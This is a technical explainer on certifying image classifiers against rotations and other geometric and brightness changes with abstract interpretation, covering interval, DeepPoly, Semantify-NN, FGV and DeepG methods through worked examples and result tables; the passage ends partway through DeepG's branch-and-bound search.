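# Certifying Image Classifiers Against Rotation, Blur and Other Structured Image Changes with Abstract Interpretation

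## What is being certified and how

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Certifying a classifier against a kind of image change, such as rotation by up to ten degrees, means proving that it returns the correct label for every image the change can produce from a given original. There are infinitely many such images, so running the network on them one at a time cannot prove this. Abstract interpretation can instead prove a property of all possible runs of a program by computing with sets that contain every possible value. It suits neural networks because they are long chains of additions, multiplications and simple comparisons.

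Small rotations and shifts make classifiers err. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They rotated each test image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about a tenth of its size, in 775 combinations, and counted it as correct only if the classifier got every combination right. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Robustness to pixel noise did not carry over to rotations and shifts. Scale has not solved the problem either. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), the large vision model DINOv2 scored below 63% when an adversary chose how to shift each image by a single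 pixel.

### The property

Take an image x whose correct label is c. Write g(θ) for the image that the change makes out of x at the transformation parameter θ, the number that sets the strength of the change, such as the rotation angle. The classifier computes a score f_i for each label i and returns the label with the highest score. The property to prove, in the form that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, use for verifying image-processing networks at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, is then:

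for every θ between θ_min and θ_max, and every label i other than c: f_c(g(θ)) > f_i(g(θ))

If several changes are combined, θ is a list of numbers and its range is a box. The property is defined for one image, so a proof for one handwritten 7 does not apply to another. Researchers therefore report a certified rate, the share of test images for which the proof succeeds.

Most work on verifying networks has dealt with small pixel changes rather than rotations. With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image in which each pixel differs from its counterpart in x by at most ε. (This is the ℓ∞ ball; other ℓp balls measure the total change differently.) A verifier can take this set directly as input, but a small ball may not contain even a slightly rotated image. Suppose a 28 × 28 image with a white upper half and a black lower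 half is rotated anticlockwise by 5 degrees. Near the right-hand side, the content moves up by about one pixel, so a pixel just above the dividing line turns from white to black, a change of 1. Any ball around the original that includes the rotated image must therefore have a radius of at least 1, which means it includes every possible image.

The problem starts at half that radius, 0.5. A uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every other image. It is therefore in the balls of radius 0.5 around both an image of a 3 and an image of an 8, and no classifier can give it both labels.

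Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, measured how much smaller the certified range becomes when such changes are enclosed in pixel balls. One change they tested was a shift in hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, where again a single angle alters all the pixels together. For one CIFAR-10 network, they computed the largest hue shift they could certify, averaged over 200 images, each tested against one randomly chosen wrong label. With a ball large enough to hold all the shifted images, the average was 0.19 degrees. Giving each pixel its own radius raised it to 1.7 degrees. Making the hue angle itself the input, and computing the pixels from it in an extra layer in front of the network, raised it to 21 degrees. A search over a grid of angles found errors at 87 degrees on average.

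The gain comes from accounting for how the pixels change together. The rotated versions of an MNIST digit form a single curve through pixel space, whereas a pixel ball around the digit has 784 independent directions. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes the general approach of bounding the parameters of the change instead of the pixels. It also argues that nobody can write down a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". Rotation, however, has an exact formula that a verifier can handle.

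### From parameter to pixels

The formula works backwards. For each pixel of the new image it finds the position in the original from which the content came. Let (u, v) be a position measured from the centre of the image in pixel widths, with u pointing right and v pointing up. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, give the inverse coordinate maps:

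| Change | Parameter | Source of the new pixel at (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle φ | (u cos φ + v sin φ, v cos φ − u sin φ) |
| Translation | shifts a and b | (u − a, v − b) |
| Scaling | factor λ > −1 | (u / (1 + λ), v / (1 + λ)) |
| Horizontal shearing | factor γ | (u − γv, v) |

A scaling factor of 0.05 enlarges the image by 5%. For a combination of changes, one applies their inverse maps in reverse order.

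The source position seldom falls on the centre of an original pixel, so the value there has to come from the pixels around it. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest. If p(m, n) is the value of the original pixel centred at (m, n), the value at any position (u, v) is

I(u, v) = Σ p(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v − n|)

The sum runs over the whole image, but a pixel a full width or more away, in either direction, has weight zero.

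In the half-white image, the pixel at (12.5, 0.5) is just above the dividing line and one column in from the right-hand edge. Before rotation it is white, with a value of 1. After a rotation of 2 degrees, its source is about (12.51, 0.06), between the last white row and the first black one, and interpolation gives 0.56. At 5 degrees the source is about (12.50, −0.59), entirely among black pixels, so the value is 0. Pixel values change less simply in real images. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) follows one pixel of an MNIST digit, at position (5, 1) in coordinates that set neighbouring pixels two units apart. After a rotation of 45 degrees, its source is (2√2, 3√2), roughly (2.83, 4.24), and its value is about 0.30.

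A pixel's value is a continuous but nonlinear function of the rotation angle. The nonlinearity comes from the sine and cosine in the rotation and from the product of two weights in the interpolation. The function can also have a kink wherever the source point crosses from one group of four neighbouring pixels into the next, and it may rise, fall and rise again as the source point moves across a pen stroke.

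Two details complete the definition. When a source lies outside the original image there is nothing to read, and the usual choice is zero padding, which fills the gap with black. Other choices are possible. To repeat the border pixels, for example, Yang and colleagues enlarge the image with copies of its border, transform it, and crop the result back to size. Changes of contrast and brightness come last and act on each pixel where it stands. With contrast parameter α and brightness parameter β, an interpolated value p becomes

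min(1, max(0, (1 + α) · p + β))

where the outer operations clip the result to the valid range. Balunović and colleagues write this step without the clipping, and Mohapatra and colleagues interpolate rotated images by a different rule, with weights that depend on straight-line distance. Both count as rotation to the eye, but they produce slightly different images, and a certificate covers only the images that its own formula produces.

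### Why a list of angles is not enough

Some changes can be certified by checking every case. A 28 × 28 image has a few hundred versions shifted by whole pixels, and one can run the network on all of them. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, in between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds. Rotations and shifts by fractions of a pixel vary continuously, so no finite list of tests can cover every case. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of a search that tries a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the classifier is right at 30 degrees and at the next angle tested, 30.00009 degrees, it may be wrong at an angle between them.

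A classifier's errors don't always fill broad, easily found ranges of angles and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, against the rotation angle and the shift, and found a rugged surface with many separate peaks. An attack that climbed the slope of the loss, the standard way of finding errors in pixel balls, often stopped at a minor peak and missed errors that a grid search found. The grid search can also miss errors between the angles and shifts it tests, so it can disprove the property by finding an error but can't prove it by finding none. A proof from finitely many computations needs a guarantee about every angle and shift in between.

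### Computing with sets

Abstract interpretation provides that guarantee by running the computation on sets. The simplest set is an interval. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example that if x lies in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30], then 3x + 2y lies in [55, 90]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this for every operation in a network, keeping a lower and an upper bound for each value. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. The centres of the output intervals are W times the centres of the input intervals, plus b, and the half-widths are |W| times the input half-widths, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Most layers then apply the ReLU function, max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP only needs to apply it to the two ends of each interval.

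An analysis is sound if it never certifies a false property. For each operation, if the input set contains every value that can occur, the output set must too. The final set then contains every possible output, however many operations are applied in sequence. If every output in that set has the correct label, so does every output that can actually occur.

The sets also usually include values that cannot occur. Albarghouthi gives the example of a tiny network that computes x + (−x), which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1], because intervals don't record that both terms come from the same x. This imprecision accumulates over many layers until the final set includes wrong labels that no real input produces. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a property that is true.

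How much precision the analysis loses depends on its abstract domain, the kind of set it computes with. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), which brought abstract interpretation to convolutional networks of up to 53,000 neurons, compares domains on four input points: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The program computes 2x₁ − x₂, and the task is to prove that the result is never below −2. The smallest result on the four points is −1. Intervals enclose the points in the box with x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], where the result can be as low as −3, so the proof fails. In a zonotope, every coordinate is a linear function of shared terms that each range over [−1, 1], so the coordinates can vary together. The zonotope in the example gives a minimum of −2, which is just enough for the proof. A general polyhedron, a region bounded by any number of linear inequalities, gives the exact minimum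 of −1, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and in an image every pixel is a variable.

Complete verifiers also exist. Given enough time, they either prove that the property holds for the set they receive or find a counterexample, but they are slow. On fully connected networks of 1,200 neurons or more, Gehr and colleagues' method needed a few minutes for properties that took the complete solver Reluplex hours.

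### Linear bounds and the ReLU

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly, a useful compromise between boxes and polyhedra, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. DeepPoly gives every value in the network an interval, plus one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound written in terms of earlier values. CROWN, a verifier published in 2018, propagates bounds of the same type, and Cohen and colleagues treat the two as one family. A weighted sum is already linear, so its bounds are exact, and in ReLU networks the bounds lose precision only at the ReLUs.

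Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output equals x, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. A linear function describes the output exactly in both cases. When l is negative and u is positive, the graph bends at zero, so linear lower and upper bounds can only approximate it.

Take x in [−1, 2]. The graph runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (2, 2). For the upper bound, DeepPoly joins the two end points by a straight line. The general formula is u(x − l)/(u − l), which here gives

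ReLU(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1)

The upper line touches the graph at both ends of the interval and lies above it everywhere between. The gap is largest at x = 0, where the line gives an upper bound of 2/3 and the true output is 0. The lower bound can be either y = 0 or y = x, both of which stay on or below the graph. DeepPoly chooses the one that leaves the smaller area between the two bounds. The area is 3 with y = 0 and 1.5 with y = x, so DeepPoly uses y = x on this interval. In general, it uses y = x when u exceeds −l and y = 0 otherwise.

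Keeping both lower lines would also be sound, and even tighter. But each later sum would then have a possible lower bound for every way of choosing one line per term, so the number of bounds would double with each term added. Using one line per side keeps the computation small. The table compares the regions on [−1, 2]; the zonotope entry is the parallelogram that Albarghouthi derives.

| Region around ReLU on [−1, 2] | Lower bound | Upper bound | Area |
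|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Zonotope | (2/3)x | (2/3)(x + 1) | 2 |
| DeepPoly | x | (2/3)(x + 1) | 1.5 |
| Both lower lines | 0 and x | (2/3)(x + 1) | 1 |

With DeepPoly's choice of y = x as the lower bound, the region includes outputs down to −1, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. But this bound preserves the relation between output and input, which often helps more in later layers than excluding negative outputs would.

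A small network from Singh and colleagues shows how DeepPoly gets tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which each lie in [0, 2]. The second layer needs an upper bound on r + q. Adding the intervals gives 4. DeepPoly replaces r and q with their linear upper bounds, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Their sum is x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels, and this is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. DeepPoly gets most of its precision from this back-substitution through the earlier layers to the inputs, and spends most of its running time on it.

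Keeping track of shared variables matters even more in the final comparison. The network ends with two scores, a + b + 1 and b, where a lies in [0, 3] and b in [0, 2]. Intervals alone show only that the first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, which doesn't prove that the first is larger. Bounding the difference of the scores as a single expression cancels b and leaves a + 1, which is at least 1, so the first label wins on every input in the square.

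### The two stages

DeepPoly takes as input a set described by intervals or linear inequalities. The rotated versions of an image form a curve, which is not such a set, so certification against geometric changes has two stages.

The first stage computes image bounds, a lower and an upper bound on every pixel that hold throughout the range of parameters. They may be plain numbers, or they may be linear bounds that vary with the parameter. For a single parameter θ the linear form is

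A·θ + B ≤ pixel value at θ ≤ A′·θ + B′

with separate coefficients for each pixel. Intervals are the special case in which A and A′ are zero. The images within these bounds include every image that the transformation can produce, and others besides.

The second stage passes this set to a network verifier, which bounds the scores. If the lower bound on f_c − f_i is positive for every wrong label i, the correct label c has the highest score across the whole set, and therefore for every transformed image. Nothing in the verifier is specific to rotation. Balunović and colleagues use DeepPoly for this stage, while Yang and colleagues use IBP.

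Gehr and colleagues had suggested that such an analysis should be able to handle rotations and translations because they have so few parameters, though the properties they tested involved brightened pixels. DeepPoly produced the first proofs for rotation. One pass over the whole range of angles was too imprecise, so Singh and colleagues split the range and certified each part separately. Mohapatra and colleagues identify a reason why better bounds alone would not have been enough. When a linear verifier of this kind proves the label for a set of images in one pass, it also proves it for every weighted average of those images. An average of one digit at widely different angles is a smear that may well resemble another digit, in which case the proof must fail even if the classifier is right at every angle.

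A proof can fail because the classifier misclassifies the image at some angle, because the image bounds include images that no angle produces, or because the verifier bounds the scores too loosely. A complete verifier in the second stage would remove only the last cause, since the counterexample it finds may be an image that lies within the bounds but is not a rotation of the original.

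## Bounding rotated pixels with intervals

The oldest method for computing image bounds also takes the least computation. It replaces the angle with an interval and evaluates the rotation formula in interval arithmetic. Apart from one sine and one cosine, the formula uses only sums, products, absolute values and maxima, which all have simple interval rules. The sine and cosine are also easy to bound. Between 0° and 10°, for example, the cosine only decreases, so its values at the two ends are its bounds.

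### From a range of angles to a source position

Take the pixel centred at (5, 1), in an image with an odd number of rows and columns so that pixel centres have whole-number coordinates. Rotate the image anticlockwise by an angle θ between 0° and 10°. The inverse map puts the source of the new pixel at

(5 cos θ + sin θ, cos θ − 5 sin θ)

Over this range, cos θ lies in [0.985, 1] and sin θ in [0, 0.174]. For the horizontal coordinate, interval arithmetic adds [4.92, 5] to [0, 0.174] and gets [4.92, 5.17], which is about two and a half times as wide as the true range, [5.00, 5.10]. The computed interval is too wide because each endpoint combines values from two different angles. The lower endpoint uses the cosine of 10° with the sine of 0°, and the upper endpoint uses the cosine of 0° with the sine of 10°.

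The interval for the vertical coordinate, [0.12, 1], is exact because the coordinate's two terms both fall as the angle grows, so they reach their lowest values at the same angle. Intervals lose precision only where one term rises while the other falls. Translation, scaling and shearing don't have this problem when applied alone, because each parameter appears only once in a coordinate.

Bounding the two coordinates separately loses more precision. As the angle changes, the source moves along an arc, and the two intervals enclose that arc in a rectangle. For the pixel at (5, 5), the arc runs diagonally across its rectangle, from (5, 5) to about (5.79, 4.06), so the rectangle includes many positions that no angle produces.

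### From a position to a pixel value

The interpolation step does more damage. In bilinear interpolation, the weight of a source pixel is the product of a column weight and a row weight. For the pixel at (5, 1), the position intervals give these weights:

| Source column or row | Weight from interval arithmetic | True range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Column 4 | [0, 0.08] | 0 |
| Column 5 | [0.83, 1] | [0.90, 1] |
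| Column 6 | [0, 0.17] | [0, 0.10] |
| Row 0 | [0, 0.88] | [0, 0.88] |
| Row 1 | [0.12, 1] | [0.12, 1] |

Suppose all six source pixels are white, with value 1. The rotated pixel is then white at every angle, because the weights at any actual position add up to 1. Interval arithmetic ignores this constraint and treats the weights as unrelated. Its lower bound uses the minimum of every weight and comes to 0.83 × 0.12, or about 0.10. Its upper bound uses the maximum of every weight and comes to 2.35. Clipping to the valid range leaves [0.10, 1], which covers most of the scale from black to white.

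Exact coordinates would hardly help in this example. They would give [0.11, 2.07] before clipping, so nearly all of the loss comes from the weights. Interval bounds can also fail for translation, where the coordinate intervals are exact. Balunović and colleagues tried them on MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction and could not certify a single image.

The loose bounds on the source position matter when they bring in pixels that the source never comes near. If column 4 is white and the other two columns are black, the rotated pixel stays black over the whole range of angles, but the upper bound of its interval is 0.14.

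All these errors shrink as the range of angles narrows. Between 0° and 1°, the all-white pixel gets the interval [0.90, 1.11] before clipping, about a tenth as wide as the earlier interval. Interval methods for rotation therefore cut the range into small pieces.

### The rotation analysis in DeepPoly

Singh and colleagues used intervals in this way in their rotation proofs. Their interpolation uses weights that decrease with straight-line distance, divided by their sum, rather than bilinear weights. They added two refinements to limit the losses. First, their analysis considers every group of neighbouring pixels among which the source might fall, narrows the position to fit each group, and takes an interval that covers the results of all the cases. Second, within each case it bounds the pixel value once by interval arithmetic and once by the range of the values being averaged, since a weighted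 average can't lie outside that range, and keeps the overlap of the two bounds. For the all-white pixel, the second bound alone gives exactly 1.

They also split the angle range more finely for computing pixel bounds than for running the network verifier. The analysis bounds the pixels over many tiny ranges of angles, encloses all the results in one box with one interval per pixel, and runs DeepPoly once on that box. With enough pieces, the box becomes almost as tight as any box can be. In the all-white example, even with plain interval arithmetic, cutting 0° to 10° into ten pieces and joining the results raises the lower bound from 0.10 to 0.88, and a hundred pieces raise it to 0.99.

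Singh and colleagues tested this on one MNIST image of a 3 and a small network with 610 hidden units. They first allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.001, then rotated the result by any angle from −45° to 65°. They reported four attempts:

| Boxes passed to DeepPoly | Pieces per box | Time for pixel bounds | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
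| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The attempt with one box and 10,000 pieces had fairly precise pixel bounds, but it failed because a single box covering 110 degrees of rotation includes too many images that are not rotations of the digit. The 220 boxes that each covered half a degree were small enough, but computing each one in a single pass made some pixel intervals too wide. The proof needed 66,000 rounds of interval analysis and took eight minutes for one image.

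### Rotation as a layer of the network

Semantify-NN, a tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, handles rotation as it handles hue, by adding layers in front of the classifier. For rotation, these layers compute the pixels from the angle.

Each interpolation weight depends only on the angle, so Semantify-NN treats it as an activation function, like a ReLU. The original pixel values become the fixed coefficients of a linear layer that combines the weights. A verifier needs only lower and upper bounds for each of these activation functions. The bounds could be linear, but Yang and colleagues describe Semantify-NN's rotation algorithm as computing intervals, and Cohen and colleagues also classify it as an interval method.

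These activation functions are hard to bound because the weight of a given source pixel is zero at most angles and rises, sometimes to 1, in a narrow range where the source position passes close by. Bounds that hold over a wide range of angles must allow for that peak at every angle. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would take about 40,000 separately certified pieces, which they considered infeasible.

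Semantify-NN reduces computation with a technique called implicit splitting. For each neuron, the verifier computes a range on every small piece of the rotation interval, merges those ranges into one, and constructs linear bounds once for all the pieces. Singh and colleagues also merge small pieces, but only at the network's input, whereas Semantify-NN merges them again at every layer.

The table shows the average angle that Mohapatra and colleagues could certify, measured as for hue. For the full-splitting column, they certified consecutive half-degree ranges, each with 100 implicit pieces. The last column gives the average angle at which a grid search found an error.

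| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit pieces | Full splitting | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 2 × 1,024 | 0.63° | 2.5° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.7° | 30.8° |
| German traffic signs, fully connected | 0.041° | 0.21° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

On MNIST and the traffic signs, full splitting closes most of the gap to the angles where errors appear. On CIFAR-10, it certifies only about a third of the angle at which errors appear. Adding more implicit pieces eventually stops helping. In a smaller test on ten MNIST images, again with half-degree ranges, the certified angle rose from 0° with one implicit piece to 50° with eight, but only to 50.2° with twenty. However many pieces are merged, a single proof for the whole half-degree must still cover the weighted averages of its images.

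### The Fast Geometric Verifier

Yang and colleagues accepted loose bounds in exchange for very fast computation. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) bounds the image's pixel values with intervals and the network's outputs with interval bound propagation (IBP). It runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which applies the same operation to many numbers at once.

Rotation doesn't obviously suit such a chip. A program that handles pixels one at a time looks only at the few source pixels near each source position. These neighbourhoods lie in different places for different pixels, and can differ in size, so the pixels do not all need the same sequence of operations. FGV gets round this by calculating a weight for every combination of new pixel and source pixel, including all the combinations that are too far apart to matter. Yang and colleagues illustrate the algorithm by scaling a 3 × 3 image by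 up to 2% either way:

1. **Coordinates.** FGV lists the centres of all the new pixels and applies the inverse map to the whole list, with an interval as the parameter. A corner pixel's coordinate of 1 becomes 1/[0.98, 1.02], or about [0.98, 1.02].
2. **Weights.** It computes an interval for the weight of every source pixel in every new pixel. The small example has 9 × 9 = 81 such weights, and an MNIST image has 784 × 784, or about 615,000.
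3. **Compression.** In images of ordinary size, typically more than 99% of the weights are zero. FGV keeps only the others, along with the row and column of each source pixel and a count of how many weights belong to each new pixel. In the example, 25 of the 81 remain: four for each corner, two for the middle of each side and one for the centre.
4. **Pixel values.** It multiplies every remaining weight by the image's value at that row and column, then uses the counts to add up the products that belong to the same new pixel.

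The top left corner of the example image has the value 0.55, and its three neighbours have the values 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. The algorithm bounds the corner's new value by [0.53, 0.57]. The true value never exceeds 0.55, because enlarging the image mixes in the darker neighbours and shrinking it mixes in the black padding. The value could reach 0.57 only if the corner kept its full weight while the neighbours also contributed. This is the same error as in the all-white example, but smaller.

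Only the last step uses the image's pixel values. The coordinates and weights depend on the transformation, its parameter range and the image size, so FGV computes them once per piece of the range and reuses them for every colour channel of every image in the batch. Yang and colleagues used the full 10,000-image test set as the batch when they certified MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The full grid of weights becomes a problem for larger images because its size grows with the fourth power of the image's side. A 56 × 56 image has almost 10 million weights before compression, and a 224 × 224 image has about 2.5 billion. Methods that propagate linear bounds through each operation of a transformation also have problems with memory and precision. To avoid these problems, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, bound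 each image transformation as a whole. They verify controllers that act on images of simulated systems, such as a cart balancing a pole.

### How fast FGV is

Yang and colleagues compared how long FGV and Semantify-NN take to compute interval bounds for one batch of rotated images. Semantify-NN runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) and handles one pixel at a time. They ran FGV on an Nvidia A100 GPU and then, to compare the algorithms more fairly, on a CPU with one image at a time.

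| Batch | Semantify-NN, CPU | FGV, GPU | FGV, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 MNIST images | 33.10 s | 0.0029 s | 0.25 s |
| 128 CIFAR-10 images | 22.81 s | 0.0026 s | 0.11 s |
| 128 Tiny ImageNet images | 62.83 s | 0.0030 s | 0.28 s |

FGV was about 8,600 to 20,600 times faster on the GPU. It was 135 to 221 times faster on the CPU, so the hardware accounts for only part of the gain. Including the time to pass the bounds through the network, the GPU version was 3,000 to 5,000 times faster.

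The paper's best-known figure, a speed-up of 60 to 42,600 times, comes from a different comparison, between FGV and DeepG, the system Balunović and colleagues use to compute linear bounds. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, DeepG took 19 seconds per image and FGV took 0.00045 seconds. The smallest gain was on CIFAR-10 with scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness combined, where DeepG took 163 seconds and FGV took 2.7. Both systems ran on the same machine, but they used different network verifiers and certified networks trained by different methods. The ratios therefore compare two complete approaches and give little information about how long the image bounds alone take.

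FGV's time per image also depends on the hardware and probably on the batch size. Cohen and colleagues ran it on an older GPU, a V100, and measured 0.0020 seconds per image for the MNIST rotations, more than four times as long. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, they measured 1.04 seconds per image when certifying 10,000 images. When certifying only 100 images on another network of the same architecture, with pieces of the same size, they measured 5.39 seconds per image. They don't explain the difference, but one would expect it if the time spent computing the weights is divided among fewer images.

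FGV's loose bounds are usable because it is fast enough to divide the rotation range into very small pieces. On MNIST each piece covered a quarter of a degree, and the pixel intervals were 0.01 wide on average and 0.12 at most. On CIFAR-10 each piece covered 0.0002 degrees, so rotations of up to 10 degrees either way took 100,000 pieces, and the widest pixel interval was less than 0.0002. Yang and colleagues reported a speed of 0.465 seconds per image, or about five millionths of a second per piece. They had trained the networks in these tests specifically for FGV. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without FGV, Cohen and colleagues found that the certified rate levelled off at 23% however small they made the pieces.

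## Bounding rotated pixels with linear constraints

An interval gives a pixel the same two bounds at every angle in a piece of the range, even if the pixel darkens steadily across that piece. DeepG, built by Balunović and colleagues in 2019, instead gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the transformation parameters. It treats the whole transformation, including the inverse map, the interpolation and any change of contrast or brightness, as a single function from the parameters to the finished pixel value. The NeurIPS conference's summary review of the paper (2019) described DeepG as apparently the first system that could verify classifiers against non-trivial combinations of rotation, translation, scaling and shearing.

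Linear bounds also let shared terms cancel, as in DeepPoly. Suppose that, as a parameter θ goes from 0 to 1, one pixel stays within 0.1 of θ and another stays within 0.1 of 1 − θ. Adding their linear bounds cancels θ and shows that the sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval bounds would put each pixel in [0, 1] and the sum in [0, 2]. The first layer of a network computes weighted sums of pixels, so a verifier that can use the linear bounds starts from much narrower ranges. Estornell and colleagues point out that DeepG requires one transformation to move the entire image, which rules out scenes such as two arms rotating in different directions.

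### The optimisation problem

DeepG divides the parameter range into splits and handles every pixel separately in each split. Write κ for the list of parameters, which for a plain rotation contains only the angle, and I(κ) for the value of the chosen pixel. A linear lower bound has the form w·κ + b, where w holds one slope per parameter. It is sound if

w·κ + b ≤ I(κ) for every κ in the split

Many lines satisfy this, including useless ones far below the curve. Balunović and colleagues want the sound line with the smallest average gap to the curve:

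minimise (1/V) ∫ (I(κ) − w·κ − b) dκ

The integral is over the split, and V is the split's volume, or its width if there is only one parameter. The upper bound comes from solving the mirror-image problem.

Under this objective, the best lower bound is the sound line that is highest at the centre of the split, because the average of a linear function over a box is its value at the box's centre, and the average of I(κ) doesn't depend on the choice of line. If the curve bulges upwards, this line joins the curve's two end points, and if it bulges downwards, the line touches the curve at the centre.

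The soundness condition is hard to enforce because it must hold at infinitely many parameter values, and the function has kinks and may have several peaks. DeepG first finds a good line that may be unsound, then bounds how far the line rises above the curve and lowers it by that amount.

### Fitting a line to samples

To find the initial line, DeepG picks N random parameter values in the split and computes the pixel's exact value at each. It replaces the integral with the average gap at these samples and requires the line to stay below the curve only at the samples. The objective and the conditions are then linear in w and b, so this is a linear program, which existing software solves exactly.

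The paper works through the pixel at (5, 1) of an MNIST digit, the one whose value falls to about 0.30 after a rotation of 45 degrees. Balunović and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 90 degrees into two splits and look at the first, which runs from 0 to π/4, or about 0.785 radians. They take five samples:

| Angle φ in radians | Pixel value | Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
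| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the curve at the outermost samples. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimal line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise one could raise it slightly without breaking any condition, and this would shrink every gap. The paper doesn't give the upper line for this example, but the same five samples give 1.02 − 0.25φ, which passes through the samples at 0.2 and 0.4.

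The fitted lower line is not yet a lower bound. At φ = 0 it is 1.07, which is brighter than white, so it is above the curve by at least 0.07. At 45 degrees it is 0.36, while the pixel's value is 0.30. Both angles lie outside the range of the samples, so the linear program had no constraint at either one.

### Bounding the worst violation

Let f(κ) = w·κ + b − I(κ). This function is positive wherever the line is above the curve, and its maximum over the split is the largest violation. More samples could reveal larger violations but could not prove that the largest had been found.

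DeepG gets a proof from a limit on how steep f can be. A function with such a limit is Lipschitz continuous, or "limited in how fast it can change", as Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, put it. (They extend this approach to camera movement.) If f has a known value at the centre of a box of parameters, it can't be much larger anywhere else in a small box. With G_i as a bound on the slope of f in the direction of parameter i, and d_i as the width of the box in that direction,

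f(κ) ≤ f(centre) + ½ (G₁d₁ + G₂d₂ + …)

for every κ in the box. The second term is an allowance for what may happen away from the centre, and it shrinks with the box.

The slope bounds come from the chain rule. Within a cell of four neighbouring pixels, the horizontal slope of the interpolated value is a weighted average of the right-minus-left pixel differences in the two rows. The vertical slope works the same way with columns. Multiplying each slope by the rate at which the source position moves in that direction, then adding the two products, gives the slope of the pixel value with respect to the angle. DeepG computes this by automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, but with intervals instead of single numbers. This gives a range that contains every slope of f in the box.

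f has no slope at its kinks, the points where the source crosses from one cell to the next. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, a later refinement of DeepG, that the largest slope at the remaining points is enough to limit how fast f can rise. This works because a continuous function can't jump at a kink, so it can't rise faster than it does on its steepest smooth stretch. Their program bounds the slope separately in every cell the source may enter and takes a range that covers all the results. They say this procedure mirrors DeepG's.

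DeepG therefore still uses interval arithmetic, but loose intervals affect its final bounds much less. In the methods of the previous section, a loose interval for a weight directly loosened the pixel bounds. In DeepG, a loose interval for a slope only makes the allowance too large, and DeepG then splits the box into smaller ones. This takes more computing time but keeps the final bound within the chosen tolerance.

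This cutting scheme is called branch and bound. DeepG keeps a list of boxes, each with an upper bound on the violation inside it, and records the largest violation v found so far at any centre. At each step, it divides the box with the highest bound, computes f at the centres of the new boxes, and updates v. It keeps only the new boxes whose bounds exceed v by more than a tolerance ε. The search stops when no box has a bound above v + ε, so the true maximum lies between v and v + ε.

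A rough calculation for the pixel at (5, 1) illustrates the search. Within this split, the source moves by at most 2.1 pixel widths per radian horizontally and 2.5 vertically. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the interpolated value changes by at most 1 per pixel width in either direction. The pixel's slope is therefore at most 4.6 per radian, and adding the line's slope raises the limit for f to 5.5. At the centre of the split, the line is about 0.20 below the curve, so f is about −0.20. From there, f can rise by at most 5.5 × 0.39, or about 2.2, within the split, which gives an upper bound of about 2.0 on the violation. This bound is useless because the line never exceeds 1.07 and pixel values are never negative, so the violation can't exceed 1.07 anyway.

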